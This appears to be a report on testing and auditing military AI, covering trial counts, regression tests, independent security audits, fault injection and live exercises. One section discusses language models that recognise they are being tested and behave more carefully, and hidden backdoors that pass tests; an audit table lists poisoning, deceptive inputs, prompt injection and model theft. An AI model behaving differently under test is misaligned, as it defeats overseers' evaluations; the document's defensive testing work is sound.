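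Newer public figures are hard to find, although the military now depends on Maven much more. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reported in September that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems. The 2024 score is therefore weak evidence of how well or badly the current version performs.

The comparison also left out an analyst working with Maven, which is how the military uses the software. An analyst who catches most of Maven's mistakes could do better than 84%, and one who trusts it too much could do worse. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, partnered with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to ask companies for a tool that could make this comparison. The tool, called an evaluation harness, would put any developer's model through the same tests and score the results.

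The harness was supposed to compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, Peck reported in Military Times. It also had to simulate stress and failing networks repeatably, run automated attacks on the models, define what counts as a good score and give no vendor a systematic advantage. Companies had until March 24 to respond. It is unclear whether the unit has since chosen a supplier or anyone has built the harness. Even without the harness, the three-way comparison is worth making, and a unit could run a small version with its own analysts and a few hundred old images.

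### How many trials

Suppose the boat fails in a proportion p of its encounters with small craft, and that each encounter is independent of the others. The chance that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. When that chance is below 5%, a clean run is good evidence that the true failure rate is lower than p. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate that the clean run has not ruled out:

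p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large n the bound is roughly 3/n. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure, or 299 by the exact formula.

If the team allows one failure, it adds the chance of exactly one, np(1 − p)^(n−1), to the chance of none and finds the smallest n that brings the sum below 5%. For a 1% limit, that takes 473 trials. The same method gives the rest of this table.

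| Failure rate to rule out | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 trials | 46 | 61 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The team has to choose a row and a column before testing starts. If it chooses 299 trials with no failures and starts over after each failure, a boat with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing on each attempt and a 22% chance of passing within five attempts.

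Small tests can also reject good systems. A boat that fails in 0.5% of encounters, half the limit, has less than a one-in-four chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. A programme that can run a longer test should usually allow a few failures, so that it is less likely to reject such a boat by chance.

The bound on the failure rate applies only to the mixture of conditions in the trials. If 15 of the 299 trials took place in fog, the lack of failures shows only that the failure rate in fog is probably below 18%. To show a rate below 1% in each of four kinds of weather, the team would need 299 trials without a failure in each, or 1,196 in total.

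#### Why the real numbers are worse

Trials of a learned model are seldom independent. Suppose the team collects 300 test images on ten trips into the harbour, 30 per trip. Images from one trip share the same light, water and passing boats, so the model will tend to get them all right or all wrong. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ measures how similar results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.2, the 300 images are equivalent to about 44 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to 6.6%. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to ten, and the bound is 26%.

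An adapting enemy causes a bigger problem because the calculation assumes that conditions in service will occur about as often as they did in the trials. Suppose a certain paint pattern makes the model overlook a hull. Random trials will almost never include the pattern, so the boat could pass all 2,995 and then fail every time against an enemy who has discovered it. More random trials would barely help, so testers have to search for such weaknesses deliberately, through a security audit.

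#### A 1% error rate in a day of strikes

The first day of strikes on Iran covered more than 1,000 targets, ten times the pace possible before Maven, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. At that pace, a 1% error rate in the target list would mean about ten wrong targets a day, and at a hypothetical 5,000 targets a day it would mean 50.

To keep the expected number of errors at one a day, the error rate would have to be below 0.1% at the slower pace and below 0.02% at the faster one. Demonstrating a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without an error, and demonstrating one below 0.02% takes 14,978. The amount of evidence a commander needs therefore grows in proportion to the pace of the campaign, but making the software faster does not produce more of it.

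Human reviewers could remove some errors if they had time. With twenty reviewers on duty at all times, each target would get about 29 minutes of one reviewer's time at 1,000 targets a day, and under six minutes at 5,000. The errors would also arrive unevenly. If they share a cause, such as a bad batch of records, an average error rate of 1% could mean no errors for 99 days and then a whole day's list of wrong targets.

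### Mixing simulated and live trials

Few programmes can stage 2,995 encounters between a boat and a kayak, so testers have to simulate most of them. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes a cycle that starts with large batches of simulated trials on a single component, such as the camera and its recognition model. Testers use the results to choose the most informative conditions and repeat those in a smaller number of realistic trials. If the two sets of results disagree, the simulator is probably wrong, so the testers fix it and rerun the batch. If they agree, the testers add components and repeat the cycle until they are testing the whole boat in realistic conditions.

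The live trials in this scheme test the simulator as much as the boat, so the formula for clean trials applies to both. If the team repeats 30 randomly chosen simulated encounters on the water and gets the same outcome every time, the simulator could still be wrong about almost 10% of conditions. A claim that the boat fails less than once in 1,000 encounters would then depend on a simulator whose error rate might be 100 times as high. The team should report both the boat's simulated failure rate and the simulator's possible error rate, because the first looks much more impressive without the second.

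Simulation also has practical limits. It is useful mainly because computers can run missions faster than real time, but some decision software works properly only at normal speed. In that case, 2,995 one-hour missions would occupy one computer for about four months. Simulators also tend to leave out messy real-world conditions, such as spray on a lens. The guidebook recommends that the government own the simulator so that the tests are independent of the developer's goals.

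Analysis on paper can find some faults before a live trial. The guidebook describes a team preparing to fly an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, a common type of learned model. The aircraft had already been through its mandatory airworthiness and safety processes. The team then used System-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which analysts map who or what controls each part of a system and ask how each command could do harm if it were missing, wrong, badly timed or applied for too long. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, including unclear handovers between the human and the software, and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures.

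A programme can also reduce the evidence it needs by adding a runtime monitor, separate software that overrides unsafe decisions. The guidebook accepts weaker evidence about the AI itself when a validated monitor is on board. Suppose the boat's model has passed 299 trials, indicating a failure rate of at most 1%, and the monitor has stopped the boat in all 29 staged failures, indicating that it misses fewer than 10%. Together, these results would support a failure rate of 0.1% after 328 trials rather than 2,995, with slightly less confidence.

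That saving depends on the monitor catching real failures as reliably as staged ones, but fog could make both the model and the monitor fail. It also depends on having a rule that simple software can check. A monitor can easily enforce a speed limit or keep a boat out of a swimming area, but no such simple rule would let it identify a school.

### What to retest after a change

If the contractor retrains the boat's camera model, the old trials tested a model that is no longer on the boat. The new model can score better overall and still fail on images the old one got right. Suppose the old model made 200 errors on 10,000 images and the new one makes 150. The new model might have corrected 120 of the old errors and introduced 70 new ones, and all 70 could be on images of kayaks.

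A regression test repeats earlier tests to check that a change has not broken something that used to work. For a learned model, a good first step is to run the old and new versions on the same inputs. Where their outputs agree, the earlier evidence still has some value, and testers can focus on the cases where they differ. The Department of Defense's manual lists a version of this method, called differential testing, among the techniques testers should draw on.

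Whatever the change was, the team should also rerun every case that has ever caused a failure and retest every serious hazard on its list, because a new model can lose abilities that seem unrelated to the update. The team needs some fresh examples too, because developers learn a little about a withheld set's contents each time they learn their score on it, so the set gradually becomes less useful. The manual requires programmes to plan for the independent set to grow.

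This table gives a reasonable minimum for the boat, inferred from the guidance rather than copied from it.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained model, same task | Side-by-side comparison, past failures, listed hazards, and enough fresh examples to support the original failure rate |
| Same model, compressed to fit a smaller computer | Side-by-side comparison and reaction times on the new computer |
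| New camera | All of the above, plus live trials |
| New harbour or new task | A new sample of conditions, with its own failure limit |
| New screen layout for the operator | Trials with operators, and a check that the steering software is unchanged |

The last row is short only if the engineers have separated the steering software from everything else. The guidebook recommends this separation, known as code isolation, because it lets testers examine minor updates quickly without repeating the safety tests.

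Autonomous weapons have a stricter rule. Under Pentagon Directive 3000.09, as the guidebook quotes it, testers must run further checks that changes made after initial operational testing have not degraded critical safety features. They must also identify any new operating state (a distinct mode such as searching or tracking) and examine how the weapon behaves in it. Changes to the rules for moving between states may require a new operational test of the whole system.

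Some models could change without an update because they keep learning after deployment. The guidebook describes a hypothetical vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change might go unnoticed until the vehicle failed to cross a ploughed field. A test shows only how such a system behaves at the time, so testers would have to repeat the regression test on a schedule and keep an earlier version ready to restore.

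Commercial language models raise the same problem more often, since their developers replace them every few months and the Pentagon wants new ones in use within 30 days of release. A month is enough time for a side-by-side comparison and a list of known hazards, but probably not for operational trials with users, who need time to learn how the new model fails.

### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as it would in service. That assumption has become doubtful for advanced language models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests such models, reported in December 2026 that one model often considered that it might be under test.

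A model could suspect a test and still behave as usual. But the finding matters for any military that relies on such models, because it makes clean test results weaker evidence of how a model will behave in service. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, 299 clean trials put an upper limit on its failure rate in tests, but its failure rate in service remains unknown.

Running more trials is an expensive remedy. If a model voices no suspicion in only one trial in ten, testers would need about 3,000 trials to collect 299 in which it voices none. Even those 299 might be misleading, because the model might not mention every suspicion and the cases that raise none could be unusually simple.

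It would be better to make the test harder to distinguish from real work. A staff could run the model alongside its normal work for a few weeks, withhold the answers from decision-makers, and compare the model's behaviour with the test results. Military exercises are not a complete substitute, because the model could recognise them from invented country names and tidy scenarios. The problem is much smaller for a model that only labels vehicles in pictures, because it has no obvious way to represent the idea of being tested. However, a hidden backdoor can produce the same good behaviour in tests.

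### Continuous testing or fixed gates

Armed forces have traditionally tested a weapon late in its development and then held a formal review to decide whether it may proceed. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared this approach with how leading companies develop products that combine hardware and software. Those companies design, test and redesign in short cycles. GAO drew four practices for military testing from their example: involving testers from the start, testing repeatedly, using digital twins (virtual copies of the product) and collecting feedback from users throughout.

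Pentagon policy included some of these practices for software and urgent purchases but largely omitted them for the two purchasing routes that account for most spending on weapons. GAO also examined eight weapon programmes and found no evidence that they had implemented the practices. Officials in nearly half of the programmes said they had not asked testers for input when they wrote their acquisition strategies. Air Force testers said that getting data and models from a contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation. Such delays are especially damaging for AI because testers need to see the training data to confirm that their withheld examples were not in it.

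The case for continuous testing is stronger for learned models than for most weapons because the models change often, their worst failures may be too rare to appear in any affordable test, and the conditions they operate in keep changing. The guidebook concludes that complete testing before deployment is often impossible and recommends monitoring systems and running test attacks on them after they enter service as well. Early testing also finds faults while they are cheap to fix. GAO argues that programmes tend to blame testing for delays that come from optimistic plans, when the tests only expose the problem.

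However, GAO's comparison does not show that continuous testing makes weapons safer, because GAO checked whether policies matched the companies' practices, not whether systems developed that way failed less often. GAO was mainly concerned with speed, since 79 major programmes expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first usable capability. A company can release a basic product and correct it after complaints, but correcting a weapon would not undo a strike on the wrong building.

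At a gate, someone must approve or reject the system against a limit they set in advance. Without one, a team that checks its results after every trial can field the system the first time the numbers look good, which is the same error as rerunning a failed test until it passes. A fielded system is also harder to withdraw once users depend on it. But approval at a gate covers only one version of the system, so if the contractor retrains the model every month, the version approved at an annual review will soon be out of use.

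The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. In November 2025, the Secretary of Defense ordered a faster purchasing system with less test oversight and simpler test requirements. GAO did not assess that order, which came after it had sent its draft report to the department. The order could bring the armed forces closer to the companies' speed, but those companies rely on having testers present from the start, and the Pentagon has been cutting its operational test office.

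The guidebook suggests task-based certification as a way to keep gates without requiring an enormous amount of testing at each one. Testers approve an autonomous system for one task at a time, as human operators qualify for different duties, and withhold approval where there is too little evidence. The supply boat might first qualify for open water in daylight, then for the harbour in daylight and finally for the harbour at night. Each approval would specify the software version, the failure limit and the number of trials behind it, and retraining the model would suspend the approvals until regression tests were complete. The boat could start carrying supplies across open water while testers were still collecting evidence about kayaks.

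## Carrying out an independent security audit

Security auditors attack a system with permission, looking for weaknesses that random trials would miss, such as a paint pattern that hides a hull from a supply boat's camera. They also check ordinary security controls, including who can log in, who can replace the model and whether anyone would notice the change. An audit starts when an official appoints the auditors and ends when they have retested the repairs.

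### Appointing the auditors and setting the scope

The boat's programme can pay for the audit, but the official who will have to accept the boat's remaining risk should choose the auditors. If the programme's manager chose them and decided whether to hire them again next year, they would have a reason to be lenient. The official should also fix the fee before work starts and receive the report at the same time as the programme does, so that nobody can soften it first.

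The auditors should not expect to win the contract to repair the defences they examine. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that they should disclose their commercial relationships in advance and submit their work to an independent quality review. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and might profit from stricter rules, but these rules are sensible.

She also warns that customers can mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for approval of the whole system. The scope should therefore name the exact software version and cover everything the hazard analysis covers. For the boat, that means the charts, the radio link, the server that sends updates and the sailor's screen as well as the camera model. The auditors should list whatever they leave out and say why.

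Auditors need the model's parameters, its training data and the system's logs. If they can only show the model pictures and read its answers, they can try to fool it, but they cannot examine its training data for tampering. They may also find evidence in the logs that an intruder has already accessed the system. When a supplier refuses access, the auditors should record the refusal as a finding, because readers will otherwise assume the auditors looked and found nothing.

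Giving auditors good access is realistic, because some enemies could learn just as much about the system by capturing a boat or recruiting an employee. An enemy may also have years to study the boat, while auditors usually have weeks, and good access partly makes up for the lost time. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, plans to measure how much access matters by giving a red team different amounts of information about the systems it attacks, according to its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025).

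The auditors then write a threat model, a statement of who might attack the system, what they want and what they can reach. A smuggler could paint a hull so that the boat fails to detect it. An enemy navy could jam the radio, and a contractor's employee could alter the training images. Each attacker calls for different tests, so an intelligence officer who knows the harbour should review the list before the test attacks begin.

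### Attacking, rating and repairing

The tests should cover at least five classes of weakness.

| Weakness | What it means | What auditors check on the boat |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Someone has tampered with the examples from which the model learns | Where the training images came from and who could change them |
| Deceptive inputs | Objects or signals make the model see the wrong thing | Whether the camera and the radar fail together |
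| Injected instructions | A language model treats text from an outsider as a command | Whether planning software ashore acts on text from untrusted sources |
| Stolen or altered models | An intruder copies the model or replaces it | Who can reach the stored model, and whether the boat runs the approved version |
| Weak access control | Users can see or change more than their jobs require | Permissions, passwords and logs |

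Human testers are slow and expensive, and they overlook some kinds of attack. Automated tools can make thousands of attempts and repeat them after every update. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, describe research that favours using both, with people directing the tools.

For language models, testers commonly report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the model do something it should refuse. Srivastava and colleagues point out that this rate varies between sessions, so auditors should report several runs. The attempts also have to suit the model's job. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of a banking chatbot, which testers should attack with questions about banking. By the same reasoning, auditors should test a model that summarises intelligence with realistic intelligence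 work.

Even a low success rate can be alarming, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 500 attempts has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The auditors should therefore also report how many attempts an enemy could make before somebody noticed.

Auditors rate the severity of each flaw by what an enemy could do to the mission with it, using the scale from the hazard analysis. Attacks are not random, so their likelihood should be judged by how much skill and access they take, and who has both. Flaws can also be worse in combination. If one lets any user alter the boat's charts and another keeps the change out of the logs, someone could run the boat aground without leaving a trace.

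Each flaw then gets an owner and a deadline, but the auditors decide whether the repair works. They should retest with new variations of the attack, because a developer who receives the exact picture that fooled the model can train it on that picture and fix little else. The repaired version also has to pass the regression tests.

The audit is finished when the auditors can no longer reproduce any of the flaws, except those whose remaining risk the responsible official has accepted in writing. Srivastava and colleagues advise repeating the attacks when an application's structure changes.

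### How independent the auditors should be

The developer's own security team, a government team outside the programme or an outside firm with security-cleared staff could carry out the audit. The table lists the likely strengths and blind spots of each.

| Auditor | Sees best | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | The code, the training data and the known weak points | Mistakes in assumptions it shares with the builders, and problems that would delay delivery |
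| Separate government team | Classified uses, real enemies and the habits of military users | New attacks on AI, if it lacks specialists, and faults in its own leaders' decisions |
| Outside cleared firm | Weaknesses it has already met at other customers | Military context, anything the customer withholds, and problems that could cost it future work |

British defence and security bodies differ in how much they rely on outside suppliers to check AI systems, according to *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 15 interviews with officials and suppliers. The intelligence agencies adopted AI early, when hardly anyone sold outside checks, so they built their own and still do most of the work themselves. The Ministry of Defence is short of AI specialists and secure computers, and several interviewees called outside suppliers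 critical to it. Officials were wary of relying on a developer's safety claims, which some compared to letting developers mark their own homework.

One interviewee wanted the government to set the criteria and thresholds, contractors and other companies to test against them, and the government to validate the results, either itself or through a third party. This is probably the best arrangement for a system that could kill people, if the validators run their own attacks rather than just read the contractor's report. The developer's team can keep searching for flaws between audits, because it is always there and knows the code.

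There may not be enough firms to validate military AI systems. Karner and colleagues found that suppliers often cannot see the training data or learn how the armed forces will use a system, which makes it hard to design a useful test. Contracts are short, and a company may not know whether its work will continue after a pilot, a risk that small start-ups struggle to bear. Many suppliers also focus on the most advanced models, while the armed forces need checks on many simpler ones.

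Buyers are scarce too. Some officials regard assurance as a box-ticking exercise or assume that anything the government has bought has already been through it. Others want an audit but cannot tell a good firm from a bad one, because no organisation certifies them. Much of the UK's defence funding for autonomy will not arrive until 2027. The two shortages reinforce each other, since firms will not train specialists for customers who may never appear, and officials who cannot find a firm they trust use their own staff instead.

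Security clearances further narrow the choice of auditor. British police officials told Karner and colleagues that they kept returning to the same handful of vetted companies because they could not describe sensitive needs to the whole market. If the armed forces do the same, the firm auditing a system may well hope to sell other things to the same customer later. The study did not count the cleared firms, and it was part of a project to help the market grow, so it is better evidence of why the shortage exists than of how large it is.

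### What past audits found

#### The Army's battlefield network

Next Generation Command and Control is a US Army platform that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with partners including Palantir and Microsoft. On September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, concluded in an internal memo that the Army should treat it as "very high risk".

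BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) gives the main findings. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or need, and the system did not log what they did. The platform also ran other companies' applications that had not been through an Army security assessment. One of these had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three more each had over 200 that still needed assessing. Chiulli judged that an enemy could probably get in, stay in and escape detection. Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* reports that Chiulli blamed the Army's way of working as well as the software, and described "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight.

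Anduril replied that the memo was an "outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Chiulli's supervisor, Leonel Garciga, called the memo part of a process for sorting and reducing security flaws. Pomerleau reported that the Army said it had since mitigated several of the risks.

These replies do not contradict the memo. A review has succeeded if it exposes serious faults and gets them repaired, and finding them in a prototype is much better than finding them in a war. Palantir's answer, like its answer after Minab, covers only one company's component, while the worst findings were about access across the whole platform. The replies also described repairs without retest results, so outsiders had to take the Army's word that the repairs worked.

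Later reports suggest that the Army changed its methods. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reported in August that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before entering service. Army Cyber Command has assessed the platform's defences alongside the trials. In one recent test, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in an application and isolated it while staff investigated. This is a clear improvement on a platform whose operators could not see what users were doing, although all of this information comes from Army officials.

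The platform now combines more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, so the checks will have to continue. According to DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026), the Army plans to send the platform's core parts to more units even though soldiers in a July exercise reported overheating equipment and unreliable connections. All the published findings from the 2025 memo concern ordinary software security. They fit the National Academies committee's view that conventional intrusions may be the larger risk, but fixing these flaws would not protect any AI model on the platform from poisoned data or deceptive inputs.

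#### GAO's review of weapons

In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), GAO examined security tests that Pentagon teams had carried out between 2012 and 2017. In nearly all the major weapons they tested during development, the teams found weaknesses that could endanger the mission. In one case, two people got into a system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. In another, the programme had corrected only one of 20 flaws found in an earlier test. Some programme officials dismissed test results as unrealistic.

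GAO reviewed the subject again in 2021 and found that programmes were testing more. But in three of the five programmes it looked at, the original contracts contained no cybersecurity requirements. A contractor with such a contract can reasonably ask for more money before it repairs anything. GAO's reviews predate most of the AI now in service, and they are mainly useful as evidence about repair and retesting, which programmes seem to neglect more than the test attacks.

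#### DARPA's red team for battlefield AI

Audits that focus on the AI itself are much rarer. DARPA started its SABER programme because researchers had shown that they could poison data and fool or steal models, but mostly in controlled settings. Nobody had demonstrated these attacks in military operations, so the agency described the risks to AI already on the battlefield as "largely unknown". *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) presented the programme to possible contractors in March 2025.

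SABER is meant to build a model red team by combining groups with different skills, including specialists in conventional hacking. It tests a ground vehicle with cameras and a laser rangefinder, and a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras. The team has to consider effects on several sensors at once, which is important because engineers often rely on one sensor to catch another's mistakes. Bastian, who manages the programme, is particularly concerned about enemies who combine different kinds of attack. The public descriptions of SABER give other auditors a useful design, but they don't report results such as failure rates.

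### Judging an audit

A report that lists 25 flaws could come from a thorough search of a fairly good system or a quick look at a terrible one. The official who commissioned it can tell the difference only by estimating how much the auditors missed.

Planting defects is one way to estimate how many flaws an audit has missed. Before the audit, a small team hides 20 known weaknesses in a test copy of the boat's software, such as mislabelled training images or an account with too many permissions. If the auditors find 16 of them, they are catching about 80%. If they also report 24 genuine flaws, the real total is probably about 24 / 0.8 = 30, which leaves six undiscovered. This estimate depends on the planted flaws being as hard to find as the real ones, and people tend to plant the kinds of flaw they already know how to look for. The team should keep a list of what it planted and keep the test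 copy away from working boats.

The commissioning official can also hire two teams to audit the same version separately. Suppose that one finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The smaller list contains 10 of the 20 flaws on the larger one, so the team that wrote it seems to catch about half of everything. Its 15 flaws should then be about half of the total:

total ≈ (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

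Suppose one audit team finds 20 flaws and another finds 15, with 10 found by both. Together they have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different flaws. The estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30, which leaves about five undiscovered. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If both teams had found only eight of the same flaws, the estimated total would be about 38, with 27 known and roughly ten undiscovered. If they had found 12 of the same flaws, it would be 25, with 23 known and two undiscovered. Whoever compares the lists has to decide carefully whether two differently worded entries describe the same flaw.

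The calculation assumes that the teams worked independently, that both examined the same unchanged system with the same access, that the reported flaws are real, and that all flaws are about equally easy to find. The last assumption is the least realistic. Suppose the boat has 60 flaws, 20 obvious and 40 subtle, and each team finds 70% of the obvious ones and 5% of the subtle ones. Each team will find about 16 flaws, about ten of which the other will also find, and the calculation will estimate a total of 26. The teams will know of 22 flaws and believe they have found 85% of the total, when they have found 37%.

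Teams with the same tools or training will also produce an estimate that is too low, because they overlook the same things. If the teams divide the work, their findings will overlap little however thorough they are, and the estimate will be too high. If there is no overlap, the formula gives no estimate. An official who hires two similar firms should treat the result as a minimum.

It is unclear what counts as one flaw in a learned model, since a paint pattern that hides a hull may work in a thousand variations. Auditors can sensibly count missing permission checks and unlogged actions, but for deceptive inputs they should report how many hours or attempts they needed to fool the model and compare that with what an enemy could manage.

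### The auditors promised at the White House

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a voluntary accord that includes outside audits. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator to assess whether it works, and put a board committee in charge of the results. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies agreed on December 3 to hire the auditors by the end of the year.

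The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the signatories promised audits without agreeing on penalties, a supervising agency or a detailed technical standard for them. Desai objects that they did not define independence or say who is qualified to do the work. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that they also set no deadline for completing the audits. A company could meet this commitment by hiring a friendly firm for a brief review.

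The four commitments do not mention military use. The auditors are supposed to check a company's own controls, particularly those against cyber, biological and chemical threats and against models that break into other systems, rather than what a customer does with the model.

Many of the military's suppliers have also not signed the accord. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) lists eight companies with agreements to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, one more than Noury's earlier count. Of the eight, only Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are signatories. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Oracle and Reflection are not, and neither are Palantir and Anduril, whose platforms combine other companies' software for military users.

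Even a signatory's auditor might not get access to the networks where the company's models run. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the agreements cover networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which handle classified information. *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* (Outlook Business, 2026) reports that OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud, keeps control of the safety software around them and has employees with security clearances involved. OpenAI can therefore probably observe some of its models' behavior on these networks, but its auditor would need clearances and the Pentagon's permission to do the same.

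An accord audit could still help the armed forces indirectly. If the Pentagon uses the same model as the public, good evidence that nobody has tampered with the model's training data applies to military use too. But the audit would not cover the military's data, the other software connected to the model or the officers who use it. The Minab officials traced the strike to failures in those areas.

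The accord's auditors will therefore probably not reach military deployments unless the Pentagon makes access for them a condition of its contracts. The Pentagon is well placed to ask for this because its technology chief, Emil Michael, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed the deadlines with the companies. Separately, a Senate bill from Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would, as Vincent describes it, require companies with defence AI deals worth at least $100 million to report to the department on their security practices and on who can access their models' parameters. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate. The companies would write these reports themselves, so the Pentagon would still need someone independent to check them.

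## Rehearsing a breakdown

A simulated breakdown can test whether the people who use a targeting aid would notice it going wrong, and what they would do next. An audit can find a flaw in the aid, but it doesn't show how people would respond to it. To simulate a breakdown, organisers can inject a fault into software, degrade a working system during a live exercise, or talk commanders and officials through a failure in a tabletop exercise.

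| Method | Best use | Typical cost | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault injection | Finding the faults that a system hides, before anyone relies on it | Days of computer time and a few engineers | How people respond under pressure |
| Live degradation | Checking that crews and equipment recover together | Vehicles, crews and safety staff, often for weeks | How often rare failures happen |
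| Tabletop exercise | Settling who may stop a system and who has to know | Half a day of senior people's time | Whether anyone would notice the failure |

Fault injection should usually come first because it is cheap and shows which faults deserve a live exercise. The tabletop exercise should also come before the live one, because a live exercise will waste a lot of money if nobody knows who has the authority to switch the system off.

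### Injecting faults into software

Engineers put a small program on a connection, such as the one that carries images to a targeting aid, and confirm that the system behaves normally while the program passes everything through. They then make the program delay, drop, alter or repeat messages, briefly or permanently. Each run with a fault needs a matching run without one, so that nobody blames the fault for an error the system would have made anyway. The engineers also have to check that the fault occurred, because a run may end before it starts.

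Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, used this method on teams of language-model agents, programs that pass work to one another to complete a task. They made more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, such as repairing software and administering a website. In their main experiments, 15,882 injected faults took effect, and 80% of these ended in a failed task.

About a fifth of the failures with complete records raised no alarm when the fault occurred. That share was 76% when part of a message was missing, 10% when an old message replaced a new one, and zero when the final evidence never arrived. A weak link that delivers fragments could therefore be more dangerous to a targeting staff than one that delivers nothing. The scoring was strict, because a run could count as a failure if the answer was right but the evidence for it had not arrived. That standard is reasonable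 for targeting, but it gives a higher failure rate than ordinary scoring would.

For *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) sorted 57,240 discussions from public software projects, found about 14,800 reported failures, and injected similar faults in roughly the same proportions into the tools that agents use. The average task-completion score fell from 8.1 out of 10 to 3.2. Yet the agents still finished more than 90% of the faulty runs, so a supervisor who watched only for crashes would have missed most of the decline. A model with six times as many parameters handled the faults no better.

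The experiment's 1,350 runs, with and without faults, took about 58 hours, and automated scoring took 18 hours. Most of the faults were permanent because people tend to report problems that persist, so Iannillo and colleagues describe the mixture as a stress test. Neither study's percentages would apply to a military system, but its developers could use the same methods with little effort.

### Degrading a live system

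In a live exercise, a crew uses real equipment while the organisers weaken or remove something the equipment depends on. The organisers first close off an area, name a safety officer who can end the exercise at once, and fit a stop control that does not run through the software under test. They tell the safety staff, but not the crew, what will fail. They start with a mild fault, such as a slow radio link, and move on to a complete loss only if the crew recovers safely. Afterwards they compare the system's logs with what the crew believed at the time.

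The US Navy's drone-boat trials in 2025 show what such exercises can uncover, although the failures were accidental, not rehearsed. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat had stalled during a test off California in July. While officials worked on the software, a second drone boat ran into it. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the second boat approaching at high speed, hitting a wave and riding up. In a separate test weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water.

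A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error caused both incidents. The problems included breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. The Navy and the boats' makers declined to comment. The reports omit the number of successful trials, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate from them.

The collision shows that a boat can become an obstacle when it stops, even though stopping is the obvious fallback when its sensors are unreliable. The harbour supply boat from earlier sections is supposed to stop whenever its camera and radar give conflicting readings. Its designers could test this function hundreds of times without discovering that the boat behind fails to avoid it. A live rehearsal should include this case, at low speed and with an inflatable dummy in place of the stopped boat.

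Live exercises are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times. American drone speedboats cost up to a few million dollars each, according to Reuters. After the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. A crew that recovers well in three live exercises has shown that it can recover, but three exercises are too few to show that it will do so reliably.

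### Tabletop exercises for commanders and officials

In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes a failure and the participants say what they would do. Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started* collects advice from people who run such exercises for companies. They recommend deciding in advance which weakness to test and how to measure success. They also add obstacles, such as a broken tool or a senior manager stuck in an elevator.

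For a targeting aid, the facilitator might announce that an ally has found outdated records in the target list, that 40 strikes are due tonight and that the officer who can suspend the aid is on a plane. The participants have to say who decides in that officer's place, which strikes go ahead and who answers the ally. An observer writes down every question that nobody can answer and assigns each one an owner and a deadline. Once the owners have answered their questions, the group repeats the scenario.

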